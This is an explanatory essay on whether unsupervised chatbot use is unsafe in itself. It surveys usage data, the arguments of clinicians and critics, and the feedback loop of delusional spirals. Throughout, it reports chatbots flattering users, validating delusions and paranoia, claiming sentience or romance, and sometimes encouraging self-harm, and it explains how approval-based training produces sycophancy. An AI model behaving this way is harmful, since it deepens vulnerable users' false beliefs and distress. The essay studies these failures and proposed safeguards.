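# Is unsupervised chatbot use intrinsically unsafe, and what safeguards would follow?

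## What unsupervised chatbot use means

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Its use is unsupervised when no responsible person sees the conversation as it happens or is in a position to step in. Most people use chatbots this way, alone on a phone or laptop. Unsupervised use became a public issue in the mid-2020s, when lawsuits and news stories alleged that chatbots had reinforced users' suicidal thoughts or delusions. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, caution that such reports are neither representative nor proof of cause, though enough have appeared to draw in clinicians and regulators. Some clinicians, campaigners and lawmakers now hold that talking to a chatbot alone is unsafe in itself. Others attribute the danger to particular products, designs or users, and think companies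 can reduce it.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Modern chatbots run on large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. When a user sends a message, the operator (the company that makes the chatbot available) uses software to combine its hidden instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text, with the new message at the end. From this text the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

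The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. It generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so if the conversation has taken a strange turn, the next reply starts from there. Companies also train their models on people's ratings of answers, which can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

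The software can answer the same question differently each time because it picks from a range of probable words. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main difference from older chatbots, whose designers wrote the content in advance and could check it. Nobody can read every reply a language model might give before it is released.

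Stored memory carries information from one conversation to another. Depending on the product and its settings, the software saves short notes about the user (a job, a diagnosis, a daughter's name) or searches old conversations for relevant passages. It then adds these to the text the model receives, without changing the model itself. Something a user typed in January can therefore shape a reply in a new conversation in March.

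A single conversation can also run for weeks, because the operator stores the transcript, the user can return to it at any time, and nothing requires the conversation to end. If it grows longer than the model can process at once, the software can drop or condense the oldest part and continue. A chatbot is available even at four in the morning and, within the subscription's usage limits, for as long as the user keeps typing, whereas a therapy session ends after an hour or so and a friend eventually goes to bed.

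### Kinds of chatbot

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer on any topic. Companion chatbots sustain a personal relationship with the user, often through an invented character. Purpose-built mental health chatbots offer something closer to treatment, mostly exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, and their developers restrict them more tightly.

Olisaeloka and colleagues looked at 21 of these purpose-built systems. The developers of twelve had retrained a language model on selected material, such as transcripts of counselling sessions. Some had also built filters around the model. In one system, ChatGPT handled ordinary conversation, but the software intercepted messages about self-harm or similar topics and sent back a prewritten reply with details of crisis lines. A version of the therapy chatbot Woebot passed every message through a filter and drew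 its answers from a library of vetted material where it could, so users never saw the model's unconstrained output.

These labels describe products, but people do not always use a product as its label suggests. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night is using a general-purpose chatbot as a companion. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, therefore defines "AI companion users" as people who have used any language model for social, emotional and personal purposes. In its survey, 31% of them said they considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said the relationship was more complicated than that. Some laws likewise define companion chatbots broadly enough to include general-purpose ones. A rule that covered only products sold as companions would miss a good deal of the companion use that happens on general-purpose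 chatbots.

### Degrees of supervision

Supervising a conversation means seeing it and being able to act on it. Supervision is strongest when a person is present, such as a nurse who sits beside a patient and can stop the exchange mid-sentence. It is weaker when a person reads the conversation afterwards. A therapist who reads last night's transcript in the morning cannot undo a bad reply, but can ring the patient before the evening. Automated monitoring with no human involved is weaker still, and the lowest level is no monitoring at all.

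How useful automated monitoring is depends on what happens when it finds something. The developers of Clare R, one of the purpose-built chatbots in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review, deliberately set a filter to flag too much and had people review what it caught. This is a form of human supervision in which a machine does the first screening. A machine can also read conversations for reasons that have little to do with the user's safety. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's advertising system uses the context of the current conversation to choose a relevant advert. OpenAI has also run automated classifiers over usage data to estimate how many users show signs of severe distress, but such an estimate does not help any particular user.

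Ordinary home use sits near the bottom of this scale. The operator of a commercial chatbot may use software to scan for some kinds of danger, but no person ever looks at most conversations. If the user runs a model on their own computer, there may be no scan either. Both count as unsupervised. So does a teenager's conversation in a bedroom while a parent cooks downstairs, because the parent could step in but would not know if there were a reason to.

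People who use a purpose-built chatbot are not necessarily better supervised. Olisaeloka and colleagues found limited human oversight even in those products. Still, Diel, Torous and colleagues point out that studies of chatbots as treatment typically involve clinical oversight, specialised chatbots or added guardrails, while much of the reported harm arose when people turned to general-purpose chatbots on their own initiative, with no clinician involved. Good results from a supervised trial are therefore weak evidence about what happens when people use chatbots unsupervised at home.

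Unsupervised users are not necessarily isolated. In Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* (2025), a small survey of 353 people who had used AI for emotional support, 74% said they would have someone else to talk to about their mental health if the chatbot went away, and 17% said they would have nobody. Even when users have someone else to talk to, that person may never learn what is in the chatbot conversation.

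### How many people use chatbots, and for what

OpenAI reported more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users in August 2026 and has since raised the figure to 1.2 billion. The true number of people is probably somewhat lower, because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own research acknowledges this problem. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in mid-2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*.

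About half of U.S. adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although the wording of the question changed in between (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). In the same survey of 5,119 adults, about a quarter used chatbots daily and 4% almost constantly, and searching for information was the most common use (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

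Estimates of emotional use range from a tenth of the people surveyed to nearly half, largely because researchers asked different groups different questions. Pew asked adults about "emotional support or advice" and broke the results down by age (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). It also has separate figures for teenagers (reported in Silberling, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, 2026). The research institute RAND asked adolescents and young adults about advice in low moments (summarised in AAPP, *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots*). The Elon researchers surveyed an online sample of about 4,000 adults (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). The AI Security Institute, a British government body, surveyed 2,000 adults in Britain (covered in AI Productivity, *One in Three UK Adults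 Now Use AI Chatbots for Emotional Support*). Diel, Weber and colleagues surveyed 812 patients with a diagnosed mental disorder at a German psychotherapy clinic (*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, 2026).

| Population | Use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US adults aged 18 to 29 | Emotional support or advice | 20% | Pew Research Center |
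| US teenagers | Emotional support or advice | 12% | Silberling, on Pew |
| US adolescents and young adults | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% | AAPP, on RAND |
| US adults who use the internet | Social, emotional and personal purposes | 27% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
| UK adults | Emotional support or social interaction | About 33% | AI Productivity, on the AI Security Institute |
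| German psychotherapy outpatients | Ever consulted a chatbot about mental health | 30% | Diel and colleagues, clinic study |
| Chatbot users in several earlier surveys | Mental health | 24% to 48.7% | Diel and colleagues, review |

Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. Pew's 10% is a share of all adults, half of whom never use a chatbot. Among those who do, the figure is about one in five, a little below the range in the last row. Elon's category is much wider than Pew's because it includes entertainment and romantic chats as well as relationship advice, Newsday reported. Companionship in the narrow sense is rarer. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that only 4% of US adults say they use chatbots for it. Emotional use also falls sharply with age, from 20% among the youngest adults to 2% among those over 65.

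Emotional use looks even smaller in companies' own data. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective", a category that included counselling, coaching, companionship and relationship advice. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classified 11% of usage as "Expressing", which includes both personal reflection and play. These figures are compatible with the surveys, because surveys count people and the companies count conversations or messages. Someone who has forty conversations about recipes and one about their divorce would count as an emotional user in a survey, but only one of their 41 conversations would count as emotional in a company's data. For assessing safety, the count of people is a better guide to how many are exposed, though it doesn't show how much each person is exposed. In the German clinic, about two-thirds of the patients who gave a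 frequency had consulted a chatbot about their mental health at least weekly.

### ELIZA and the first objection

The worry is much older than language models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who largely repeats the patient's statements back. ELIZA picked out keywords, so a user who mentioned their mother would get a request to hear more about her. The program did not understand what users typed or what it replied. Diel, Weber and colleagues recount that users still found it comforting and empathetic, which surprised Weizenbaum.

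Weizenbaum described what troubled him in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). His secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested storing people's conversations to look through overnight, they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. Meanwhile, some psychiatrists had begun to imagine computers that would treat hundreds of patients an hour. Weizenbaum thought this should not happen even if it worked. He believed that therapy depends on one person's understanding of and respect for another, and that a machine that only produces the right sentences should not take that role.

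Weizenbaum's objection to machines standing in for therapists was moral. He had no data on whether ELIZA harmed anyone, and a better program would not have resolved his objection. The present dispute is broader and also covers uses such as getting help with a tax form. But he had already seen people confide in a program that understood nothing and want privacy while they did it.

### Three readings of the claim

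"Unsupervised chatbot use is unsafe" can mean at least three things. People often switch between them without saying so, and each would justify a different law.

On the strongest reading, unsupervised chatbot use is intrinsically unsafe because open-ended private conversation with an AI is itself the hazard, and no feasible design change would make it acceptable. Weizenbaum's objection takes this form, although he based it more on dignity than on danger. If the claim is true, better filters and gentler replies cannot solve the problem, and the only options are a ban or a rule that people may use chatbots only under supervision. The claim is very hard to establish because it covers designs that nobody has built yet. A death that followed months of conversation with one product may be damning evidence against that product, but extending the conclusion to every possible chatbot requires a further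 argument about what all of them must have in common.

Others mean that chatbots are unsafe by default, in the sense that the law should treat each one as unsafe until its operator shows that adequate safeguards are in place. Regulators already handle new medicines in much this way. This position concerns who carries the burden of proof, so a person can hold it while expecting most chatbots to pass. It leads to testing before release, some form of approval and duties to report what goes wrong. The difficulty is defining "adequate", because somebody has to decide how much harm is tolerable, compared with what alternative, and who checks the operator's evidence.

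On the mildest reading, chatbots are unsafe for some people, such as children or those prone to psychosis, or in some uses, such as months of nightly conversation about a single fixed idea, and acceptable otherwise. Diel, Weber and colleagues cite research that links unsupervised use by people with mental health problems to later problematic use, which is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it. The safeguards that follow are targeted ones, such as age checks, detection of users in crisis, and limits on particular features. They all depend on operators being able to tell who is at risk. A clinic has a diagnosis on file, but a chatbot's operator has mainly what the user types, and finding warning signs there requires a person or a program to read private conversations.

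## The argument that unsupervised chatbots are unsafe in themselves

Few people who call unsupervised use unsafe set out their argument step by step. Still, the worries that psychiatrists, psychologists and engineers have voiced since 2025 add up to one, and it starts from five premises:

1. A general-purpose chatbot answers anyone, including people in crisis whom it cannot reliably recognise.
2. Its readiness to agree and its constant availability make some of these people worse.
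3. Nobody else is present to notice.
4. Testing before release cannot rule out rare failures in open-ended conversation.
5. With a billion users, rare failures are numerous, and some are fatal.

Someone who accepts all five has good reason to call chatbots unsafe by default. But an operator might still find a way to catch the failures in time, so the five premises do not make private conversation with an AI intrinsically unsafe. That conclusion needs one more:

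6. No feasible safeguard can do the missing supervisor's work.

### People in crisis and the replies they get

Companies build chatbots for the general public, which includes people whose conditions put them at greater risk. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body of US psychologists, makes this point in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Disclaimers probably don't help much. In *Warning*, an article for the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) expects people who shouldn't use chatbots to use them whatever the label says.

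Recognising those people from text alone is hard, even for software with plenty of time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, used a language model to search 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The model flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and the researchers who checked them agreed about 69. It flagged 133 as expressing violent thoughts, and they agreed about only 82. These checks measured only false alarms. The researchers could not label every message by hand, so nobody knows how many the model missed, and they point out that people often use euphemisms for suicide.

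The second premise requires only that *some* people get worse. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, has described a dozen patients whose psychotic episodes grew worse after obsessive chatbot use. He does not think the chatbots caused the psychosis, and many of the patients had other risk factors, such as earlier mental illness or drug use. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, he compares chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer without giving it to every smoker. Prior illness may not be necessary, though. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman with no history of psychosis who developed delusions during intense chatbot use.

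The wider evidence is weaker. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, but the participants had come forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers say they found only correlations. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* covers an April 2026 survey of 1,242 psychologists. In it, 36% reported patients who were growing dependent on a chatbot and 15% reported patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions, but 68% of those whose patients talked with chatbots regularly said the patients felt supported or validated. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, so people with strong views may be over-represented. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026)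 describes growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with emotional harm, but little evidence that it causes harm across whole populations. It is fair to accept that some users get worse, but much too early to say how many.

Unsupervised use means, by definition, that nobody else is present, but whether anyone finds out later is a question that needs evidence. Often nobody does, at least among young people. In a US survey of people aged 12 to 21, 63.3% of respondents had not discussed their use of chatbots for mental health advice with anyone, according to Awesome Capital's *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026).

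A friend or therapist who did know could disagree, and Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) identifies the lack of such pushback as one reason these conversations escalate. However, human company does not guarantee pushback. Sakata compares what he sees to *folie à deux*, a shared delusion in which two people reinforce each other's beliefs, which psychiatrists knew about long before chatbots existed.

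### Rare failures and a billion users

Testing cannot settle the matter, because even a perfect record only limits how high the failure rate could be. If a share *p* of conversations ends in a dangerous failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A perfect record therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/*n*, since those would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. After 30,000 flawless conversations, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is still possible. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take three million flawless conversations, all typical of real use. Even a rate of one in a million would mean 1,200 failures a week if each of 1.2 billion users had one conversation a week.

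In actual tests, chatbots still show some harmful behaviour, and the tests may make them look safer than they are. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported harm and asked newer models to write the next reply. Every model behaved better than the chatbots in the original transcripts but still showed some of the harmful behaviour. Even GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind most of the original conversations, did much better when the researchers reran it on the same histories than it had in real life. This is partly because they had picked conversations that went badly. But the test also left out stored memory and the operator's hidden instructions, so it may underestimate how often such behaviour occurs in some real products. The researchers warn against treating a good score as proof of clinical safety.

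Short tests can also miss harm that develops gradually during a conversation. Martin Monperrus, a professor of software technology in Stockholm, and the software engineer Stenqvist argue in an interview with Frances (2026), *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, that harm often develops this way. A chatbot may answer the first mention of suicide well but become more accommodating as the user pushes back, so they propose testing with simulated patients who keep talking for 20, 50 or 100 exchanges. They also insist that rigorous testing is possible, though such tests could expose a common failure without ruling out a rare one. The two were building a business around the method, which clinicians had not yet validated.

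The University of Michigan's *AI and mental health* cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimates that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations that referred to suicidal plans or intentions and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million users at the time, so 0.15% was 1.2 million people. The same share of today's 1.2 billion users would be 1.8 million. These estimates are automated, and no clinician diagnosed anyone.

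More importantly, these figures count people in distress, whom the chatbot may have helped, harmed or left as they were. To estimate deaths, one would have to multiply by the share who receive a dangerous reply and by the share of those who die because of it, then subtract the people whom a good reply saved. Moore and colleagues offer a figure for the first share. After 69 messages with suicidal thoughts, chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases, and discouraged it or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. But those messages came from people whose experience had been bad enough to report, so applying 9.9% to all 1.8 million would be a serious mistake. Nobody has a usable figure for the other steps. The fifth premise is very plausible because the starting number is so large, but we don't know how many people die or how that harm compares with the benefits.

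All this is a good reason to put the burden of proof on operators. They hold the data, users cannot inspect the product, and Virginia's legislative staff found no independent, verifiable system of safety testing or incident reporting for commercial chatbots. Mandatory reporting would also begin to supply the missing figures.

### Whether software can replace the supervisor

A good supervisor would notice that something was wrong, disagree with the user, stop the conversation if necessary and get help. The sixth premise implies that no safeguard will ever do these jobs well enough.

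Justin Angel, a software engineer who works on AI and psychotherapy, disagrees that unsupervised chatbots are unsafe in themselves. Interviewed by Frances (2025) in *How Can Chatbots Be Made Safe for Psychiatric Patients*, he describes experiments in which researchers retrained models on examples of polite disagreement and reduced sycophancy by 10% to 100%. A second chatbot can also supervise the first and monitor for high-risk situations. He estimates that making a commercial chatbot safe would take more than $100 million and a team of at least 100 people, which a large AI company can afford. According to TBPN Digest's *UCSF psychiatrist Dr. Keith Sakata has seen 12 AI-related hospitalizations* (2025), Sakata has similarly proposed that a separate AI monitor conversations for abnormal patterns and step in with a reality check.

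Angel also concedes that no method removes sycophancy completely, and his best evidence is weaker than he suggests. He argues that general-purpose chatbots can be safe for emotional support because specialised therapy chatbots have shown good results, but he also says those products are safer partly because they can pass users to human clinicians. Their success is therefore little evidence of what software can do without people.

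A defender of the sixth premise can also object that a supervising chatbot is itself a language model, which nobody can test exhaustively either. Suppose the first model gives a dangerous reply in one conversation in 1,000 and the second misses one dangerous reply in ten. Together they would let through one in 10,000, but only if their mistakes were independent. Two models with similar training may well fail on the same strange conversation, in which case the second would reduce the risk by much less than a factor of ten.

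The strength of this reply depends on what "the supervisor's work" means. If it means catching every dangerous conversation, no safeguard or human can do it. If it means doing about as well as an attentive relative or a competent nurse, whether a safeguard can do it is still an open empirical question. The second meaning is the sensible one, because we keep hospitals open even though nurses miss things.

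Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review conversations that software has flagged and join the chat themselves. Once a responsible person can step in, the conversation is no longer wholly unsupervised, so a defender of the sixth premise might count this as a concession. The practical effect of a law would depend greatly on which kind of supervision it required. Requiring a person to read every conversation that a billion users have would amount to a ban, whereas a team that responds to alarms might be affordable if the alarms are accurate enough.

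### Where the main critics stand

The clearest claim that general-purpose chatbots cannot be made safe comes from outside medicine, in *Chatbots: Unsafe at Any Speed*, an essay by Jeffrey Snover, the software engineer who created Microsoft's PowerShell. Snover starts with a routine step in safety engineering, which is to define the system, its goal and its losses, meaning the outcomes to avoid. The goal of a general-purpose chatbot is to answer whatever the user asks. He reasons that a goal without limits brings losses without limits, so engineers can only patch one failure after another. He calls a safe general-purpose chatbot "metaphysically impossible" and proposes a "Chatbot for X" instead. A banking chatbot, for example, would check that every message and every reply concerned banking, and would block the rest.

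Unlimited questions do not imply unlimited losses, because a single rule, such as never encouraging a suicidal person to act, covers infinitely many possible conversations. Enforcing the rule every time is very hard, but this is again the problem of rare failures, which is a matter of probability, not logical impossibility. A reader commenting under the essay also criticizes the remedy, arguing that a banking chatbot that explains why the bank refused a loan needs to know about law, economics and much else, so its boundary keeps expanding.

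Narrow products can also do harm on their own subject. Briefly's *AI Therapy Skipped the Most Important Step* recounts the case of Tessa, a chatbot associated with the US National Eating Disorders Association. Its operator added generative AI without the association's knowledge, and Tessa then gave weight-loss advice to a woman who had long struggled with an eating disorder. Snover accepts that a purpose-built chatbot can still be wrong and regards such errors as ordinary software problems, but this error was dangerous for that user. His filter also has a gap when users raise other subjects. If a customer who cannot repay a loan writes that they want to die, the banking chatbot would block the message as off-topic, which would avoid a harmful reply but give the customer no help.

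Frances sounds almost as absolute, though his position is milder. He set out his case most fully in *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers*, written with Ramos, a student at Johns Hopkins University, and published in Psychiatric Times in 2025. ("Iatrogenic" harm is harm that treatment causes.) They argue that companies should never have released chatbots without extensive safety testing, regulation and continuous monitoring, and that chatbots should be "contraindicated" for suicidal patients. They attribute to chatbots an "inherent, and thus far uncontrollable" tendency to excessive engagement and blind validation. The words "thus far" suggest that this tendency could be fixed, and Frances and Ramos go on to ask for a fix. They also call chatbots excellent supportive therapists for people with everyday stress or mild problems. They acknowledge that their evidence consists of anecdotes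 and stress tests.

Frances therefore holds that chatbots are unsafe by default for the public and unsafe at present for some patients. He told Psychiatric Times (2025) that supervised use between therapy sessions could be beneficial. His writings are not entirely consistent. In the same month that he and Ramos called for an agency to enforce safety standards, he wrote in *Warning* that regulating AI is probably impossible.

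The American Psychological Association advises people not to rely on chatbots for psychotherapy, though it allows that they may be suitable as an addition to an ongoing relationship with a therapist. Its *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (November 2025) describes chatbots' ability to manage a crisis as "limited and unpredictable". The association asks developers to detect and interrupt harmful conversations, encourage breaks and limit memory, and it asks lawmakers for standards and a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. By asking for these changes, it implies that better design can help. It is stricter about young people. In testimony to the US Senate for the association, Prinstein (2025) said they must not be the targets of "a sweeping experiment".

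The Stanford group, which has read more of the harmful conversations than almost anyone, does not ask for a ban either. In Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, four researchers connected with the project list nine measures, including limits on sycophancy, effective transfer of users in crisis, independent evaluators, and separate legal categories for therapeutic products and general-purpose models. Moore told Stanford HAI that the trouble was more the badly calibrated social behaviour that developers had built into the models than an evil AI.

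Sakata, who sees some of the worst outcomes in hospital, says explicitly that AI needs regulation and guardrails and that governments should not ban it. So the clinicians and researchers who know the harm best mostly accept some version of the first five premises but not the sixth. Even Snover says at the end of his essay that he is very optimistic about a single interface that passes each request to one of many "certifiably safe AIs", which would seem like a general-purpose chatbot to the user.

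### Cars, medicines and therapists

Snover and Sakata both compare chatbots to cars but reach different conclusions. Sakata told Slow Boring, "We don't ban cars because of crashes. We add seat belts." Snover recounts that most Americans blamed crashes on bad drivers until Nader blamed the cars, particularly the Chevrolet Corvair with its dangerous suspension, and federal safety standards followed. The comparison does support designing a product for vulnerable or careless users when its maker can predict that such people will use it. But Nader's campaign led to seat belts and padded dashboards in general-purpose cars, not to separate cars for shopping and commuting, so his example fits Sakata's position better than Snover's.

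The comparison with car crashes fails because harm from chatbots is harder to document and reproduce. A crash leaves a wreck and a police report, and engineers can repeat it with a dummy. A conversation that slowly isolates someone may leave no trace outside the transcript, and no two conversations are alike. Driverless cars are a closer parallel. One paper contrasts the chatbot Tessa with Waymo, whose cars covered millions of monitored miles with safety drivers, inside strict geographic limits, before the company began limited operations. Under that model, a company must earn the right to remove supervision. Chatbot companies mostly skipped the supervised stage. Adding it now would be awkward because people may confide less when they know somebody is reading, so a supervised trial could miss the conversations that matter most.

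Frances and Ramos prefer the comparison with prescription medicines. A new drug in the United States must pass laboratory research, randomised trials and expert review, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find that its benefits outweigh its risks. Regulators approve drugs even though trials of a few thousand patients cannot reveal every rare side effect, so monitoring continues after approval. Such monitoring suits chatbots well for the same reason. The medicine model underlies "unsafe by default" and has support among doctors. In a 2026 survey of more than 2,000 members of the American Psychiatric Association (2026), a different body from the psychologists' APA, 77% supported FDA clearance for AI mental health tools.

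A drug, though, is a fixed substance with a stated use and dose, whereas a general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses and its operator may change the model several times a year. It is unclear what a trial should measure when one participant wants a recipe and another wants to talk about a divorce. Frances and Ramos themselves complain that the FDA's existing, optional process is so slow that chatbots are obsolete by the time they get through it. The word "contraindicated" also fits poorly, because a doctor or pharmacist checks whether a medicine's warning applies to the patient. When someone uses a chatbot alone, only the software could make that check, and the argument's first premise is that it cannot reliably recognise such patients.

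The comparison with licensed therapists fits when a chatbot does a therapist's job. The APA advisory lists the safeguards for human professionals: clinical training, a code of ethics, a duty to report danger and a state board that can enforce standards. A chatbot has no licence that a board could revoke. But therapists also see patients alone, and this is acceptable because they are competent and answerable, so private conversation with a vulnerable person cannot be the whole hazard. A law could try to create the same conditions for chatbots by requiring testing and making operators liable.

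On the other hand, people have always discussed their troubles with friends, priests and bartenders, who are not licensed therapists, and most chatbot use has nothing to do with therapy. A poor therapist harms some of their few dozen patients, whereas a flaw in a popular model reaches every user at once, and so does its correction.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Books, search engines and telephones also serve anyone, in private and on a large scale. A suicidal person can find a dangerous passage in a library, and a telephone company cannot know which calls will lead to serious harm. If the five premises show that chatbots are unsafe in themselves, they seem to show the same about the telephone network.

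Proponents of the argument can reply that a chatbot adapts to its user, unlike a book, and that, unlike a telephone call, it involves no other person who may notice that something is wrong. Sakata draws a similar contrast with radio and television, which have long featured in delusions about secret messages. A chatbot is available around the clock and, he says, "tells you exactly what you want to hear".

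This answers the objection, but it makes the argument depend almost entirely on the second premise, that chatbots readily agree and are constantly available. Those are the features a company can most easily change. It can train a model to disagree more, or make it stop after two hours. The more the argument relies on sycophancy to distinguish chatbots from books, the harder it is to maintain that no redesign would help. A defender can correctly answer that some sycophancy remains after every known method of reducing it, and that even a blunt chatbot adapts to its user. But these points support caution about present designs more than a conclusion about all possible designs.

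Others object that human supervisors fail too. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* points out that people in outpatient therapy also die by suicide, and argues that the real question is whether chatbots make things better or worse. Frances concedes that human therapists say foolish things and do not always admit it. M3 Global Research, a market research company, cites a Stanford finding that chatbots failed to respond safely in about 20% of crises, compared with 7% for human therapists. The figure is second-hand and is weak evidence about current models. If it is roughly right, therapists did much better than chatbots but still sometimes failed. But a user alone at night can rarely turn to a therapist instead. The alternative may be a friend, a search engine or nobody, and a chatbot that compares badly with a therapist might still compare well with those.

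Refusing to talk can also do harm. The APA acknowledges that some young people and other vulnerable users may have no other private or psychologically safe outlet, for instance because their home is unsafe. Despite their criticisms, Moore and colleagues cite clinical research that talking about suicidal thoughts can benefit patients. They also count it as appropriate when a chatbot acknowledges a user's pain, which happened after 66.2% of the suicidal messages. A chatbot that stopped responding at the first mention of suicide would withdraw this support just when the user had started to talk about it.

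Frances would answer that such a person needs a human being. That is surely right where one is available, but the APA's advisory cites a lack of providers and of insurance cover as reasons people turn to chatbots. A chatbot's availability does not make it safe, since a listener who sometimes encourages self-harm may be worse than none. Whether closing the conversation would save more people than it abandons depends on what they do next. Displaying a crisis line's number helps only those who call it. Many participants in the Stanford study went through repeated crises while messaging a chatbot, which led the researchers to doubt that phone numbers are enough for everyone.

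## How harm can build up in a long private conversation

One flattering reply rarely hurts anyone. People who think a chatbot's agreement can harm users mostly have a feedback loop in mind. The chatbot agrees with something the user believes, the user becomes more confident in it, and that confidence shapes the next reply. If this continues until the user firmly holds a false belief, the result is a delusional spiral.

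### The feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux*, a 2026 paper in *Nature Mental Health* by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, describes this loop most fully. In its example, a user tells a chatbot that their teammates went to lunch without them and asks whether the others are trying to exclude them. The user admits that they may be overthinking it.

The chatbot has only the user's account of the lunch. A colleague might know that the others had a meeting at noon, but the chatbot has no such information to weigh against the user's suspicion, and its training makes it more likely to agree. It might reply that being left out hurts and that the user should trust their instincts.

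This reply is now part of the text from which the model generates the next one. Language models adapt to patterns in the text they receive, which researchers call in-context learning. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the longer a conversation runs in one direction, the more strongly it shapes what the model produces next. When the user asks how to deal with the team, the conversation already presents the exclusion as real, so the model is likely to produce advice about hostile colleagues. If a note saved to the chatbot's memory leaves out the original "maybe", the suspicion can carry over into a new conversation as a fact.

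Some users carry a chatbot's personality from one conversation to the next by hand. One participant in the Stanford-led study of chat logs asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another. The median conversation in those logs had only 14 messages, although some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. A spiral can therefore continue across many conversations, most of them short.

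In the same logs, users and chatbots took up each other's themes. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. The romance may not have prolonged them, since someone already absorbed in a chatbot is likely both to declare love and to keep typing.

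Finally, the user may consult other people less. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it cannot reject them, and so lose chances to test their beliefs against someone else's. The evidence for this step is indirect. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults, in which those given a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. However, people can start asking a chatbot for advice and still ask their friends.

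Dohnány and colleagues tested part of the loop in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. A third rated how paranoid each message was. Paranoia on either side predicted paranoia in the other side's next message. However, no human took part, and the researchers had instructed the simulated chatbot to adopt one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. Two of the researchers report similar dynamics in patients at their clinics. The idea that the loop drives illness in real people is still a proposal, and the researchers call much of it speculative.

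### Why training on approval produces sycophancy

Training a chatbot on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes it more likely to give the kinds of reply that people rate highly. This training is a large part of why chatbots are polite and useful.

People tend to like hearing that they are right. Dohnány and colleagues point to two well-known biases: people favour information that supports what they already believe, and they reason towards conclusions that comfort them. If raters give an agreeable reply a high score, the score doesn't show whether they valued its correctness or its pleasantness, so training reinforces both. The company uses ratings as a proxy for what it wants, such as accuracy or the user's long-term welfare, but the model learns to produce whatever is rated highly. It can therefore learn to flatter users even if nobody at the company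 intended it. Dohnány and colleagues compare this to judging academics by how often others cite them.

Raters also judge replies too early to catch some kinds of harm. They can tell whether one reply about the missed lunch seems kind, but not how forty such replies would affect someone over a month. Making the chatbot kinder may even increase the harm. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate users' mistaken beliefs.

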